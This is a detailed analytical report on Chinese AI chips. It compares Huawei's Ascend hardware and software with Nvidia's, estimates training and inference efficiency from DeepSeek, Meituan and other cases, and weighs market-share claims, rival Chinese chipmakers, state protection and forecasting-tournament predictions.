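Shan and colleagues found that only two software systems, CANN and CUDA, ran DeepSeek's V4 well on the day it was released. Only CUDA had done so for DeepSeek's earlier V3 and R1 models. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend support for several of its own kernel libraries.

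Analysts disagree about how mature CANN is. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's software ecosystem "already mature" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028, or even 2027. Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA. They may have different users in mind. DeepSeek can write its own kernels and gets help from Huawei on launch day, but a smaller company with an unusual model needs code that already works.

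### From theoretical speed to delivered work

The amount of training that a cluster completes in a given time depends on four factors:

delivered work = number of chips × theoretical speed × utilisation × productive time

Utilisation here is measured only while training is running. Productive time is the share of total time left after failures, restarts and repeated work. A cluster that runs at 30% utilisation and makes progress 60% of the time delivers 18% of its theoretical capacity.

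The most detailed public measurements on Ascend come from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which describes post-training the largest version of V4 on 910C chips. The team reached 11.67% utilisation with open-source settings. Utilisation rose to 34.22% after they changed how the model was divided among the chips, coordinated the chips better with the servers' ordinary processors, and rewrote slow kernels.

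Blablová and Rahman give the 910C a theoretical speed of 752 TFLOPS in FP16. That implies each chip's useful computing speed rose from about 88 to 257 TFLOPS. An H100 would reach 257 TFLOPS at only 26% utilisation.

The team also measured where the time went before its improvements. Communication took 52% of the time that the chips spent running kernels:

- Combining partial results from different chips took 25%.
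- Passing data between successive parts of the model took 19%.
- Sending tokens to the right experts took 8%.

The team credits Huawei's fast links for the low overhead of routing data to the model's experts. That supports Huawei's argument that its large systems suit mixture-of-experts models, but the other traffic was still heavy.

Matrix multiplication kept the circuits it used busy more than 90% of the time. V4's sparse attention, which looks up only the most relevant earlier tokens, was much less efficient. Its kernels took about a quarter of the computing time but used the arithmetic circuits for only about a tenth of that time. They spent most of the rest fetching data and working out which data to fetch.

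The team built an AI agent to tune the slowest kernels. Agents that do this well could reduce the advantage CUDA gets from years of human work, although Nvidia can use them too.

### Pangu and the attempt to train R2

Huawei trains its own Pangu models on Ascend chips. According to Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (2026), Huawei reported about 30% utilisation for a tuned run of Pangu Ultra on roughly 6,000 Ascend processors. Huawei's engineers knew the chip well and could adapt the model to it, so an outside company might do worse. The figure excludes time lost to failures. In 2025 Blablová and Rahman noted that each of Huawei's disclosed training runs had used only several thousand chips, compared with hundreds of thousands at the frontier.

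Like Pangu, Spark 3.5 was an early model trained on Chinese chips. The speech-technology company iFLYTEK released it in January 2024, and it was reportedly the first language model trained entirely on such chips.

DeepSeek had more trouble. In mid-2025, social media posts claimed that it had trained its planned R2 model on Ascend 910B chips. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train R2 on Ascend but could not complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI doesn't say which part of the system failed. *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference*, an earlier Tom's Hardware article, cited a warning that Chinese processors were unreliable in long training runs.

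Failures matter less in inference than in training. If a server fails during inference, the operator can send its users to another server, but a training run may have to restart from the last saved copy of the model.

### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Part of its official service ran on Huawei chips from the first day. But DeepSeek warned that throughput would be limited until Huawei shipped 950PR systems in quantity in the second half of the year, according to Chow and Chen in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*.

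DeepSeek has since published much more about inference. On 1 December it released the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash, the smaller version of the model, on Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). It also published figures from two hours of live service. Requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, and the median wait for the first output token was 277 milliseconds (Faisal, *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950*, 2026).

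The wait was probably this short because DeepSeek had stored the results for most of each prompt from earlier requests. In Huawei's tests of DeepSeek-R1, a 910C read 6,688 tokens per second, so one chip would have needed about 15 seconds for a new prompt of that length. DeepSeek's figures show that Ascend chips can support a busy commercial service, but not how many Nvidia chips would do the same job.

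How DeepSeek used Ascend in training is less clear. Reuters reported that V4 was partly trained on the chips, but Huawei's statement didn't specify which stage, Cunningham notes. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform in May 2026. It found that Zhipu AI was the only notable lab whose documentation said it had trained on Ascend. DeepSeek's documentation did not, despite the press reports.

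"Training" includes both pre-training and post-training, which can use chips very differently. In reinforcement learning, a post-training method, a model generates many possible answers and then learns from the ones that score well. Generating the answers is inference, which takes up most of the time. DeepSeek could therefore have done much of V4's post-training on Ascend while using only Nvidia chips for pre-training.

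Updating all of V4's parameters is harder, but a Huawei-led team said in June 2026 that it had done so on a small scale, using a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The Shenzhen institute's utilisation figures appear to come from the same project. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, called the result a leap but added that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training in general.

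### Meituan's LongCat 2.0

Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is the strongest public evidence that Chinese chips can pre-train a large model. Meituan released it on 30 June 2026 and called it the first trillion-parameter model to complete training and inference on "a 50,000-chip domestic compute cluster", according to The Next Web's *China’s Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips*.

The cost of pre-training can be estimated from the size of the model and the amount of text. For each token, a model performs about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. LongCat is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens:

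6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

If every parameter had been active, the total would have been 33 times higher. The formula leaves out some of the computation, such as attention, so the result is approximate.

The length of the run also depends on the chip, which Meituan didn't name. Cunningham thinks it was Huawei's 910B or something similar, because Meituan said its accelerators had less memory than the 80 gigabytes of Nvidia's H800. The 910B has 64 gigabytes and the 910C has 128. But the 910C consists of two dies with 64 gigabytes each, so Meituan could have been describing the memory of each die. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* lists the memory per die as one of the clues that led others to identify the chip as a 910C.

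The table shows how long 50,000 chips would need at 30% utilisation. It uses theoretical FP16 speeds of 376 TFLOPS for a 910B or one die of a 910C, and 752 TFLOPS for a complete 910C.

| Productive time | 910Bs, or single dies of the 910C | Complete 910Cs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21 days | 10 days |
| 75% | 28 days | 14 days |
| 60% | 34 days | 17 days |
| 40% | 52 days | 26 days |

Cunningham estimates that training took about 33 days, which implies that it made progress about 63% of the time. Meituan said only that training took more than a month, according to Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026). That fits the first column fairly well. If Meituan used 50,000 complete 910Cs, its utilisation or share of productive time must have been lower than in any combination in the second column.

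Meituan's figure also puts a rough ceiling on the cluster's efficiency. To finish in 30 days, 50,000 910Bs would have to deliver about 21% of their theoretical capacity after all losses, and complete 910Cs about 10%. A longer run would mean lower efficiency in both cases.

An early version of Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, describes the run as taking "millions of accelerator-hours". This is too vague to check the estimate against, because 50,000 chips use 1.2 million accelerator-hours in a day. Meituan also says the run had no rollbacks, meaning that its engineers never had to undo part of the training because the model had gone wrong. It didn't publish the run's utilisation, failure rate or time spent on recovery.

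Meituan designed the model and the cluster around the limits of its chips. One part of LongCat stores common sequences of tokens in a table with 135 billion parameters, which replaces some calculation with memory lookups. The company also grouped up to 48 machines into tightly linked units, which it says increased training throughput by about 30%.

These efforts produced a good model, but not a frontier one. Meituan compared LongCat with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was then about four months old. LongCat scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming skill. That put it ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*. Cunningham found that LongCat ranked lower on outside benchmarks, near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

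Meituan's account is plausible, and the arithmetic works without unrealistic assumptions, but almost all the evidence comes from Meituan itself. If the account is accurate, Chinese companies can complete a pre-training run of 10²⁵ operations on Chinese-designed chips. Those chips could still contain foreign dies and memory, as Huawei's older Ascend chips did.

### Do four Huawei chips equal one Nvidia chip?

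According to a leaked transcript of a private question-and-answer session with investors in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series (Blackwell) chips.

Cunningham tested this ratio against the GB300, a product that combines the B300 with an Nvidia processor:

| What one GB300 is compared on | Ascend chips needed to match it | Basis |
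|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | About 2 | Specifications |
| Arithmetic in the same number format | About 5 | Specifications |
| Inference | 3 to 5 | Model |
| Frontier training | 8 to 10 | Model |

The ratios for inference and training come from Cunningham's calculations of how whole systems would perform. They aren't measurements of the two chips doing the same work.

For inference, Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascend chips could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with the large version of V4, including prompt tokens. In a SemiAnalysis benchmark, a rack of 72 GB300s processed about 79 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 4,000 GB300s would process 4.4 trillion, so Liang's ratio looks reasonable. But this compares a measured Nvidia result with a modelled Huawei one, and the Nvidia test used shorter prompts and software tuned for Nvidia's chips.

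The training ratio depends more on assumptions. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days to pre-train a model the size of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, while 50,000 Nvidia GB300s would need about five. The Nvidia chips' faster arithmetic explains a factor of about 4.5 in this roughly tenfold difference. The remaining factor of about two implies that the Nvidia cluster would use about twice as large a share of its theoretical speed.

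That second factor could shrink. The Shenzhen team's 34% utilisation was already slightly higher than the 30% Cunningham assumed for LongCat. If Huawei's customers matched the efficiency of Nvidia clusters, the training ratio would fall to between four and five. But the Shenzhen team used only about 1,000 chips, and a cluster 50 times larger would lose more time to failures.

The few public measurements are hard to compare:

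- DeepSeek found that the 910C delivered about 60% of the H100's inference performance. On paper it has 76% of the H100's FP16 speed and almost the same memory bandwidth, so some of its capacity was going to waste.
- The Chinese company MiniMax says its M4 model produces 1,589 tokens per second on each 950DT, about the same as rival models on the GB300, according to Downing (2026), in *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*. MiniMax saves scarce high-bandwidth memory by moving the KV cache to solid-state drives.
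- Shan and Patel benchmarked the 950PR's arithmetic and memory separately. Such tests can show whether a chip meets its specifications, but not how well it serves a complete model.

On the same model, a GB300 should produce roughly twice as many tokens per second as a 950DT when memory bandwidth is the limit. MiniMax's result would suggest that the two chips are equal, but it compares different models, and a model with fewer active parameters produces more tokens on any chip. Such comparisons can even make an older chip look faster. In Huawei's own tests, the older 910C produced 1,943 tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1, more than MiniMax got from the 950DT, although the 950DT has more bandwidth.

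A fair test would run the same model on both chips, with the same prompts and the same maximum wait for each user. In June 2026 Shan and colleagues said they were planning such a test of Huawei's chips against Nvidia's H200 and B200. Until such results exist for the GB300, four to one is a sensible estimate for inference, but it probably understates Huawei's disadvantage in training.

The ratio for energy may be lower still. Cunningham estimates that the 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as the GB300, while the 910C uses about three times as much. If that is right, Huawei's newer chips need more space and networking for inference than Nvidia's, but not much more electricity.

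### Why Chinese models are closer to the frontier than Chinese chips

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. Epoch AI puts Huawei's chips about four years behind Nvidia's.

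Chinese labs also use Nvidia chips, which is a large part of the explanation. Blablová and Rahman's data cover 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024, more than 90% of which were trained on Western hardware. In 2024 about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 910Bs. Many of the Nvidia chips were weakened versions for the Chinese market, but smugglers probably brought in tens of thousands of better ones. Cunningham thinks that DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important training runs. Kimi's three-month lag is therefore poor evidence of what a lab could do with Chinese chips alone.

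Training a strong model also takes fewer chips than the size of the largest data centres might suggest. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token. Cunningham estimates its pre-training took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, assuming Moonshot used as much text as Meituan. If H100s delivered 40% of their theoretical FP16 speed after all losses, about 7,800 of them could do the pre-training in 90 days. The same job would take about 27,000 Ascend 950DTs on Cunningham's assumptions.

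The final run uses only part of the computing power a project needs, because a lab first has to test designs and train smaller models. If the final run accounts for a fifth of the total, the whole project would need about 10,000 H100s for a year. A leading Chinese lab could plausibly assemble that many chips from earlier purchases and rentals abroad.

A lab could do the same with Huawei's chips, but this would use up much of the supply. Cunningham estimates that a mostly domestic project on the scale of Kimi K3 would need between 50,000 and 100,000 chips of the Ascend 950 generation for much of a year. Epoch AI expected Huawei to make 320,000 950DTs in 2026, a forecast that now looks too high. One such project could therefore take between a sixth and a third of a year's production, while other companies competed for the rest.

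The two lags also measure different things. A lab can make up for slower chips by using more of them, running them for longer or designing a model that needs less arithmetic. Benchmark scores don't show how much extra hardware, time or design work this took, how many users the lab can serve or how many experiments it had to give up. For example, the chip shortage limited DeepSeek's throughput after the launch of V4, which no benchmark of the model would have shown.

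LongCat gives a better idea of what Chinese chips can produce on their own, and it was further from the frontier than Kimi. Hardware can't explain all of that gap, since Meituan's AI team formed only in 2023 and has less experience than the leading labs. A clearer test will come if Nvidia's shipments to China remain stopped and the new rule on remote access works. Chinese labs would then have to move more of their pre-training to Ascend as their Nvidia chips aged, and the gap between their models and the frontier would show how much the hardware matters.

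## Buyers, rival chip companies and state support

Chinese AI companies run their own models on chips from Nvidia, Huawei and other firms, so their purchases would be good evidence of chip quality if the US and Chinese governments didn't limit their choices. Washington has kept Nvidia's best chips out of China since 2022, and since 2025 Beijing has discouraged or blocked purchases of the Nvidia chips that Washington allows.

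### What buyers chose before Beijing intervened

In an interview quoted in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), Jensen Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the American controls. Huawei's nine-month lead on paper in 2019 and 2020 evidently did little to reduce Nvidia's share.

In 2024 Chinese companies could choose between Huawei's 910B and Nvidia's weakened H20. Early that year they no longer thought Nvidia's weakened chips were much better than cheaper Chinese ones, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2024). But that year's legal imports of Nvidia chips were about five times Huawei's reported output of 910Bs. Huawei's limited supply explains some of that difference. The H20 also had the advantages of running CUDA and having more than twice the 910B's memory bandwidth, though it had less than half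 the FP16 speed.

Demand for the H20 was still strong in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Nvidia had told investors its sales forecast for the quarter to July would have been $8 billion higher without the export restrictions.

Software was Chinese companies' main worry about domestic chips, according to Huxiu's *华为发布Peerium计算架构与灵衢总线，昇腾芯片中国市场占有率超英伟达* (2026). Liao Heng, the chief scientist of Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon, told journalists in September 2026 that software had also been Ascend's first obstacle, because a generation of researchers had grown up with CUDA. Liao argued that the gap had since narrowed because leading labs have to write new low-level code (custom kernels) for the newest models whether they use Nvidia or Ascend. This argument applies mainly to labs with their own kernel engineers.

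### How Beijing changed the test

In the summer of 2025, Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again in return for 15% of the revenue. By September, Beijing was pressing China's technology companies not to buy Nvidia's China-specific chips, according to The Star's *Huawei bypasses Nvidia AI chips in touting key breakthrough for China* (2025). ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) links Beijing's change in policy to Washington's earlier ban on the H20, which had shown how suddenly supply could stop.

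In the same week that Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips, Tencent announced that it had "fully adapted" its infrastructure to domestic hardware, according to Semafor's *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements* (2025). The announcement is weak evidence of the hardware's quality because Tencent had an obvious political reason to make it then. Tencent also didn't say how much of its work ran on Chinese chips.

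Nvidia's sales of data-centre chips to China fell to almost nothing in the quarter to October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). In November Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30% complete.

Washington approved sales of the H200 the following month, but Chinese companies still couldn't buy it freely because Beijing also had to approve the imports (China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026)). Nvidia's sales forecasts no longer include revenue from licensed H200-generation chips in China, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026).

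### Does Ascend outsell Nvidia in China?

On 17 September 2026, a journalist asked Huawei chairman Eric Xu about the company's market share. "Based on the data we have collected, Ascend has surpassed NVIDIA," Xu replied, according to Huawei's English press release, *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (Media OutReach Newswire, 2026). In a Chinese summary of the session, *华为开创AI时代计算架构* (母, 2026), Xu is more cautious, saying that Ascend "should" (应该) already have passed Nvidia. Both versions include his warning that Nvidia's share was hard to measure. He gave no figures and didn't say what period the claim covered or whether it referred to chips or money.

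Less than a month later, Reuters reported figures from the research firm IDC that contradict the claim, at least for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China (34% of the market) and Huawei 572,000 (28%), according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). But Huawei was catching up quickly. Nvidia's shipments had fallen 44% from a year earlier, which means they had been about 1.2 million, while Huawei's had risen from just over 300,000.

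Other estimates differ widely:

| Estimate | Nvidia or all foreign firms | Huawei or all Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| IDC, chips shipped, first half of 2026 | Nvidia 34% | Huawei 28% |
| Bernstein, 2025 | Nvidia about 40% | Huawei about 40% |
| Bernstein, forecast for 2026 | Nvidia about 8% | Huawei about 50% |
| TrendForce, AI servers, forecast for 2026 | All foreign firms 21% | Chinese chip firms 56%, internet companies' own chips 23% |

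The Bernstein figures come from ABC News, and the TrendForce figures come from *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026). *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* (Mujtaba) puts Huawei's share higher, at 60% in 2026, and Nvidia's at zero.

Bernstein's forecast for 2026 is incompatible with IDC's count. If the 678,000 chips that Nvidia shipped by June were 8% of the year's total, Chinese buyers would have to receive about 8.5 million chips in 2026, and they received about 2 million in the first half. Bernstein may have measured sales by value, or left out chips that IDC counted. TrendForce's forecast could still be right if few foreign chips arrive in the second half.

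IDC's figure of 678,000 Nvidia cards is puzzling. Nvidia said H200 shipments to the region brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in its second quarter, ServerNews reports. Its total revenue in the following quarter was $115.8 billion (Wraight (2026), *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*). One percent of that would pay for about 39,000 H200s at an assumed $30,000 each, so licensed H200s can account for only a small part of IDC's figure. The rest could include less powerful cards, older stock and smuggled chips. IDC didn't say which products it had counted, or whether they included the B200 and B300, which Nvidia can't legally sell in China (ifeng's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026)).

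The product mix matters because an H20 and a B300 each count as one chip. The table converts IDC's counts to H100-equivalents under different assumptions.

| Shipments, first half of 2026 | If every chip was | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 678,000 | H20 | About 100,000 |
| Nvidia, 678,000 | H200 | 678,000 |
| Nvidia, 678,000 | B300 | About 1.5 million |
| Huawei, 572,000 | Ascend 950PR | About 290,000 |
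| Huawei, 572,000 | Ascend 910C | About 460,000 |

Huawei could have supplied more than four times as much computing power as Nvidia, or less than a fifth as much.

Xu's claim is easier to defend for legal sales in the months around the interview. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October would be about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. Huawei averaged 286,000 chips a quarter in the first half of the year, which would bring in $3.4 billion a quarter at the 950PR's price of about $12,000. Ascend was therefore probably outselling Nvidia's licensed chips in both units and revenue by the autumn, but Xu's statement doesn't show that it was ahead of all the Nvidia chips entering China.

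### What market share proves under restrictions

Suppose Chinese companies want 3 million chips and all of them prefer Nvidia's. If the US and Chinese governments allow only 300,000 Nvidia chips into China and Huawei can make 1.5 million, Huawei will have 83% of sales even though it was no buyer's first choice. Its share would depend on how many chips it could make and how many Nvidia chips the governments allowed in.

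The real market is similar in that Huawei can't keep up with demand. Its market share therefore shows that buyers consider its chips good enough to use, but not that they consider them better than a rival's.

Scarcity also affects prices. By September 2026 Huawei was quoting almost as much for the 950DT as Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's much faster B300. A buyer with free access to both chips would probably not pay that much for the 950DT.

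According to a fuller Chinese transcript of the September session, Xu said customers choose Ascend for geopolitical reasons and to avoid depending on one supplier, even though it has "some gaps" with competitors. Outside China, Huawei supplies only a few customers, who either want an alternative to Nvidia or can't get one elsewhere. Sales in a country where buyers can get both Nvidia and Huawei chips would be a much better test of quality, but Huawei doesn't have enough chips for such a test.

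Chinese companies' market share shows that their chips are useful for some work. Huawei could not have shipped 572,000 chips in six months to companies that found them useless, especially since many of those companies are under pressure to release competitive models. But market share provides little evidence of how well the chips handle the most demanding work. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported in July that Chinese companies had passed half the market while Nvidia remained dominant in training the most advanced models.

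Chinese buyers can still choose between Chinese suppliers, so competition among those suppliers is better evidence of quality than their combined share against Nvidia.

### Cambricon's losses and profits

Cambricon, founded in 2016, first became known for designing AI circuits used in Huawei's phone chips. Huawei provided more than 95% of its revenue in 2017 and 2018, then replaced Cambricon's designs with its own. Cambricon turned to data-centre chips and listed its shares in Shanghai in 2020. It lost money every year through 2024, including almost 1.3 billion yuan in 2022, the year the US government put it on a trade blacklist.

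Cambricon's revenue rose more than 40-fold from a year earlier to 2.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, and it made a profit of about 1 billion yuan. It forecast revenue of 11 to 12 billion yuan for the whole year. Cunningham estimates that it shipped 142,000 chips in 2025, which would mean roughly 80,000 yuan per chip, about the price of Huawei's 950PR.

Cambricon's profit shows that customers were buying its chips in large numbers, but it came in the year that the H20 became hard to get. The company also depends on very few buyers. Its largest customer provided about 79% of its revenue in 2024, and if that customer switched suppliers, Cambricon could lose much of its growth, as it did when Huawei switched.

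In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Cambricon planned to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026. Cambricon called media reports about its production plans false. IDC estimated that Cambricon had 5% of the market in the first half of 2026, or about 100,000 chips. That is faster than its 2025 pace but far short of the reported plan.

### Biren and the loss of its foundry

Biren launched its BR100 in August 2022 and promised more than 1,000 TFLOPS in a 16-bit format. That was over three times the speed of Nvidia's A100 and slightly faster than the H100, which Nvidia had announced a few months earlier. Biren designed the chip for TSMC's 7 nm process.

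Biren had some evidence that the design worked. It entered a smaller version, the BR104, in MLPerf, an industry benchmark with published rules. In September 2022 the BR104 beat the A100 at running BERT, a language model from 2018. But BERT was far smaller than the models companies would soon want to run, and the test did not measure training.

After the new American controls came out in October 2022, TSMC stopped making Biren's chips while it checked whether they were covered. The United States blacklisted Biren a year later. The BR100 never reached the market in volume, and Biren went on to sell smaller products. Cunningham reports that Biren has disclosed more than 10,000 deployed chips in total, fewer than Huawei shipped in an average week in early 2026.

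Biren's failure to deliver the BR100 shows why a Chinese design made abroad is a poor basis for predicting what a Chinese supply chain can produce. The failure isn't good evidence that Biren's engineers couldn't design a competitive chip.

### Moore Threads and MetaX

Moore Threads, founded in 2020 by a former head of Nvidia's China business, began with graphics cards. Its MTT S80, released in late 2022, had a theoretical speed of 14.4 TFLOPS in 32-bit arithmetic, compared with 12.7 for Nvidia's mid-range RTX 3060. Independent reviewers found that many games wouldn't run, and the rest often ran about as well as on Nvidia's cheapest cards from years earlier. Later drivers (the software that lets a computer use the card) improved the results considerably on the same hardware, so software caused much of the original gap.

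Those tests show how far a product can fall short of its specifications when its software is new. They are weak evidence about the AI chips Moore Threads sells now, because a graphics card has to support thousands of games, while an AI chip can succeed by supporting a few popular models.

MetaX, founded the same year by former AMD engineers, sells AI chips for training and inference. Like Moore Threads and Biren, it still had losses larger than its revenue in 2024.

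| Company | Revenue, 2024 (yuan) | Net loss, 2024 (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | 1.17 billion | 0.45 billion |
| MetaX | 0.74 billion | 1.4 billion |
| Moore Threads | 0.44 billion | 1.6 billion |
| Biren | 0.34 billion | 1.5 billion |

These losses are normal for young chip companies, which have to pay for years of design before they sell anything. Because of the losses, the companies needed investors' money to survive, and all three of the newer ones listed their shares between December 2025 and January 2026.

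Moore Threads' shares rose by about 425% on their first day in Shanghai and MetaX's by about 690%, while Biren's rose by 76% in Hong Kong. Cunningham reports that shares in the memory maker CXMT, which had far larger revenue, rose by nearly 500% on their first day. Loss-making designers and an established manufacturer had similar first-day gains in mainland China, which suggests that the gains reflected demand for scarce chip shares more than any judgement about products. The listing documents are more useful than the share prices because they contain audited revenue, losses and customer lists, which private companies can keep secret.

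### Chips from Baidu and Alibaba

Two of Huawei's larger competitors, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin, began inside internet companies. On IDC's figures, T-Head had 7% of the market in the first half of 2026, or about 140,000 chips, which put it ahead of Cambricon. Kunlunxin had 4%, or about 80,000 chips.

Baidu said in 2025 that it had switched on a cluster of 30,000 Kunlunxin P800 chips, which is large enough to train substantial models. It didn't give the cluster's utilisation or failure rate in the announcement. Kunlunxin has also won orders from suppliers to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company.

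Both chip units have a guaranteed customer in their parent company, as HiSilicon did with Huawei's phones. The parent can fit the chip to its own models and fix problems without a sales negotiation. But a parent's purchases are weaker evidence of quality than a competitor's, because Alibaba, for example, has reasons to use T-Head's chips even when another supplier's are slightly better.

### Idle data centres and incompatible chips

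While China's leading labs were short of chips, many of the country's data centres had too little work. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that, according to Chinese media, up to 80% of new computing capacity was unused. A few months later, Reuters reported that many centres were using only 20 to 30% of their capacity and that the government planned a national network to sell the surplus. At 25% use, each hour of useful work has to cover four hours of fixed costs for the building and chips.

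Local governments had encouraged construction to attract investment, and some developers had no experience running AI systems. Many centres were in western provinces, where power is cheap but the distance to users in eastern cities adds delay. Such centres can't easily relieve a shortage at a lab that needs tens of thousands of identical chips in one place. These reports describe 2025, and rising demand may have filled some of the centres since.

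Using chips from several vendors adds to the problem. Cunningham notes that they have different software, communication systems and number formats, so an operator can't simply combine them into one training cluster. A centre with 1,000 chips from each of four suppliers has four small clusters instead of one with 4,000 chips. Platforms such as SenseTime's SenseCore and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's DeepLink can send separate jobs to different chips, which works for inference, experiments and fine-tuning, but there is little public evidence of anyone training a single model across several vendors' chips.

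Suppliers other than Nvidia and Huawei shipped 38% of the chips in IDC's count, or about 760,000. If each supplier has its own software, developers must repeat much of their work for every chip they support, and most will support the popular ones first.

Subsidies can hide the cost of using weaker chips. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used domestic chips. Companies had complained about higher power costs, because the Chinese chips needed 30 to 50% more electricity than the H20 to generate the same amount of text. Halving the bill would more than cover the operator's extra electricity costs, but local governments would pay for the discount.

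### The case for protecting the market

Supporters of protection have a serious argument that economists apply to many young industries. A new supplier's product is worse at first, so buyers who are free to choose won't use it. Without buyers, the supplier has little revenue for research, its engineers don't see how the product fails under real workloads, and nobody writes software for it. Temporary protection can break that cycle.

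China's chip industry offers some support for this. SMIC now tests Chinese immersion lithography machines, a kind of help that SMEE long lacked, and DeepSeek has published code that other Ascend users can adopt. SMIC and DeepSeek had less reason to do this work when they could easily buy foreign products.

Chinese suppliers' revenue is growing too. Morgan Stanley estimated that they would sell about $21 billion of AI chips in 2026 and supply 86% of a $67 billion market by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. But Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion in a single quarter without any sales to China, Wraight reports, which is $21 billion about every 15 days. Protection gives Chinese firms enough money to keep developing chips, but nowhere near enough to match Nvidia's spending, and that money is split among at least 11 companies.

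Protection can also weaken the pressure to improve. A supplier that can sell every chip it makes has less reason to lower prices or fix problems that affect only some customers. China has limited this risk by keeping several domestic competitors. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments in the first half of 2026, but the other two did not, even though chips were scarce. Buyers may have rejected those two suppliers' products, or the suppliers may not have been able to get enough wafers and memory.

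The argument depends on protection ending, or at least on buyers being able to refuse a bad chip. Xu expects worldwide supply to catch up with demand around 2029, and thinks China may take longer. If Chinese companies can then import Nvidia's chips and still buy Ascend, their choice will be much better evidence of quality than any market share from 2026.

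## Forecasting tournaments, prediction markets and public predictions

In December 2023 the forecasting website Metaculus opened a tournament on Chinese AI chips to support research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. According to Metaculus' *Chinese AI Chips* (2023), Erich Grunewald of IAPS wrote the questions. He also wrote a primer for forecasters with Chris Phenicie, an independent researcher. The questions have deadlines and most of the answers are probabilities, so outsiders can usually check them much more easily than predictions that executives and analysts make in interviews.

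### Who took part

The first round dealt mainly with manufacturing: transistor density, process nodes, lithography machines and the market share of Chinese foundries. It also covered whether Nvidia, AMD or Google would have AI chips made in China before 2033. A second round, in January 2024, added questions about frontier AI models and large chip orders.

By June 2026 the density question had 44 forecasters and the node question had 49, few enough that a handful of newcomers can noticeably move the combined forecast. Forecasters also disagreed widely. On one question about chip orders, the combined forecast was 50%, but the middle half of the individual forecasts ran from 22% to 75%.

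An archived copy of a Metaculus page can show forecasts from long before the date it was saved, which makes changes in the forecasts harder to trace. One copy of the node question, saved in June 2026, has the same percentages as a copy from January 2025. The number of forecasters normally only rises, so comparing that number across copies helps put them in order.

### Transistor density by 2027

Metaculus asked whether a Chinese factory would achieve a process with more than 150 million transistors per square millimetre before 1 January 2027. The table gives each forecast and the Brier score it would receive.

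| Date | Forecasters | Chance of "yes" | Score if "no" | Score if "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | ? | 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| By July 2025 | 25 | 75% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Between August and November 2025 | 29 | 79% | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| June 2026 | 44 | 21% | 0.04 | 0.62 |

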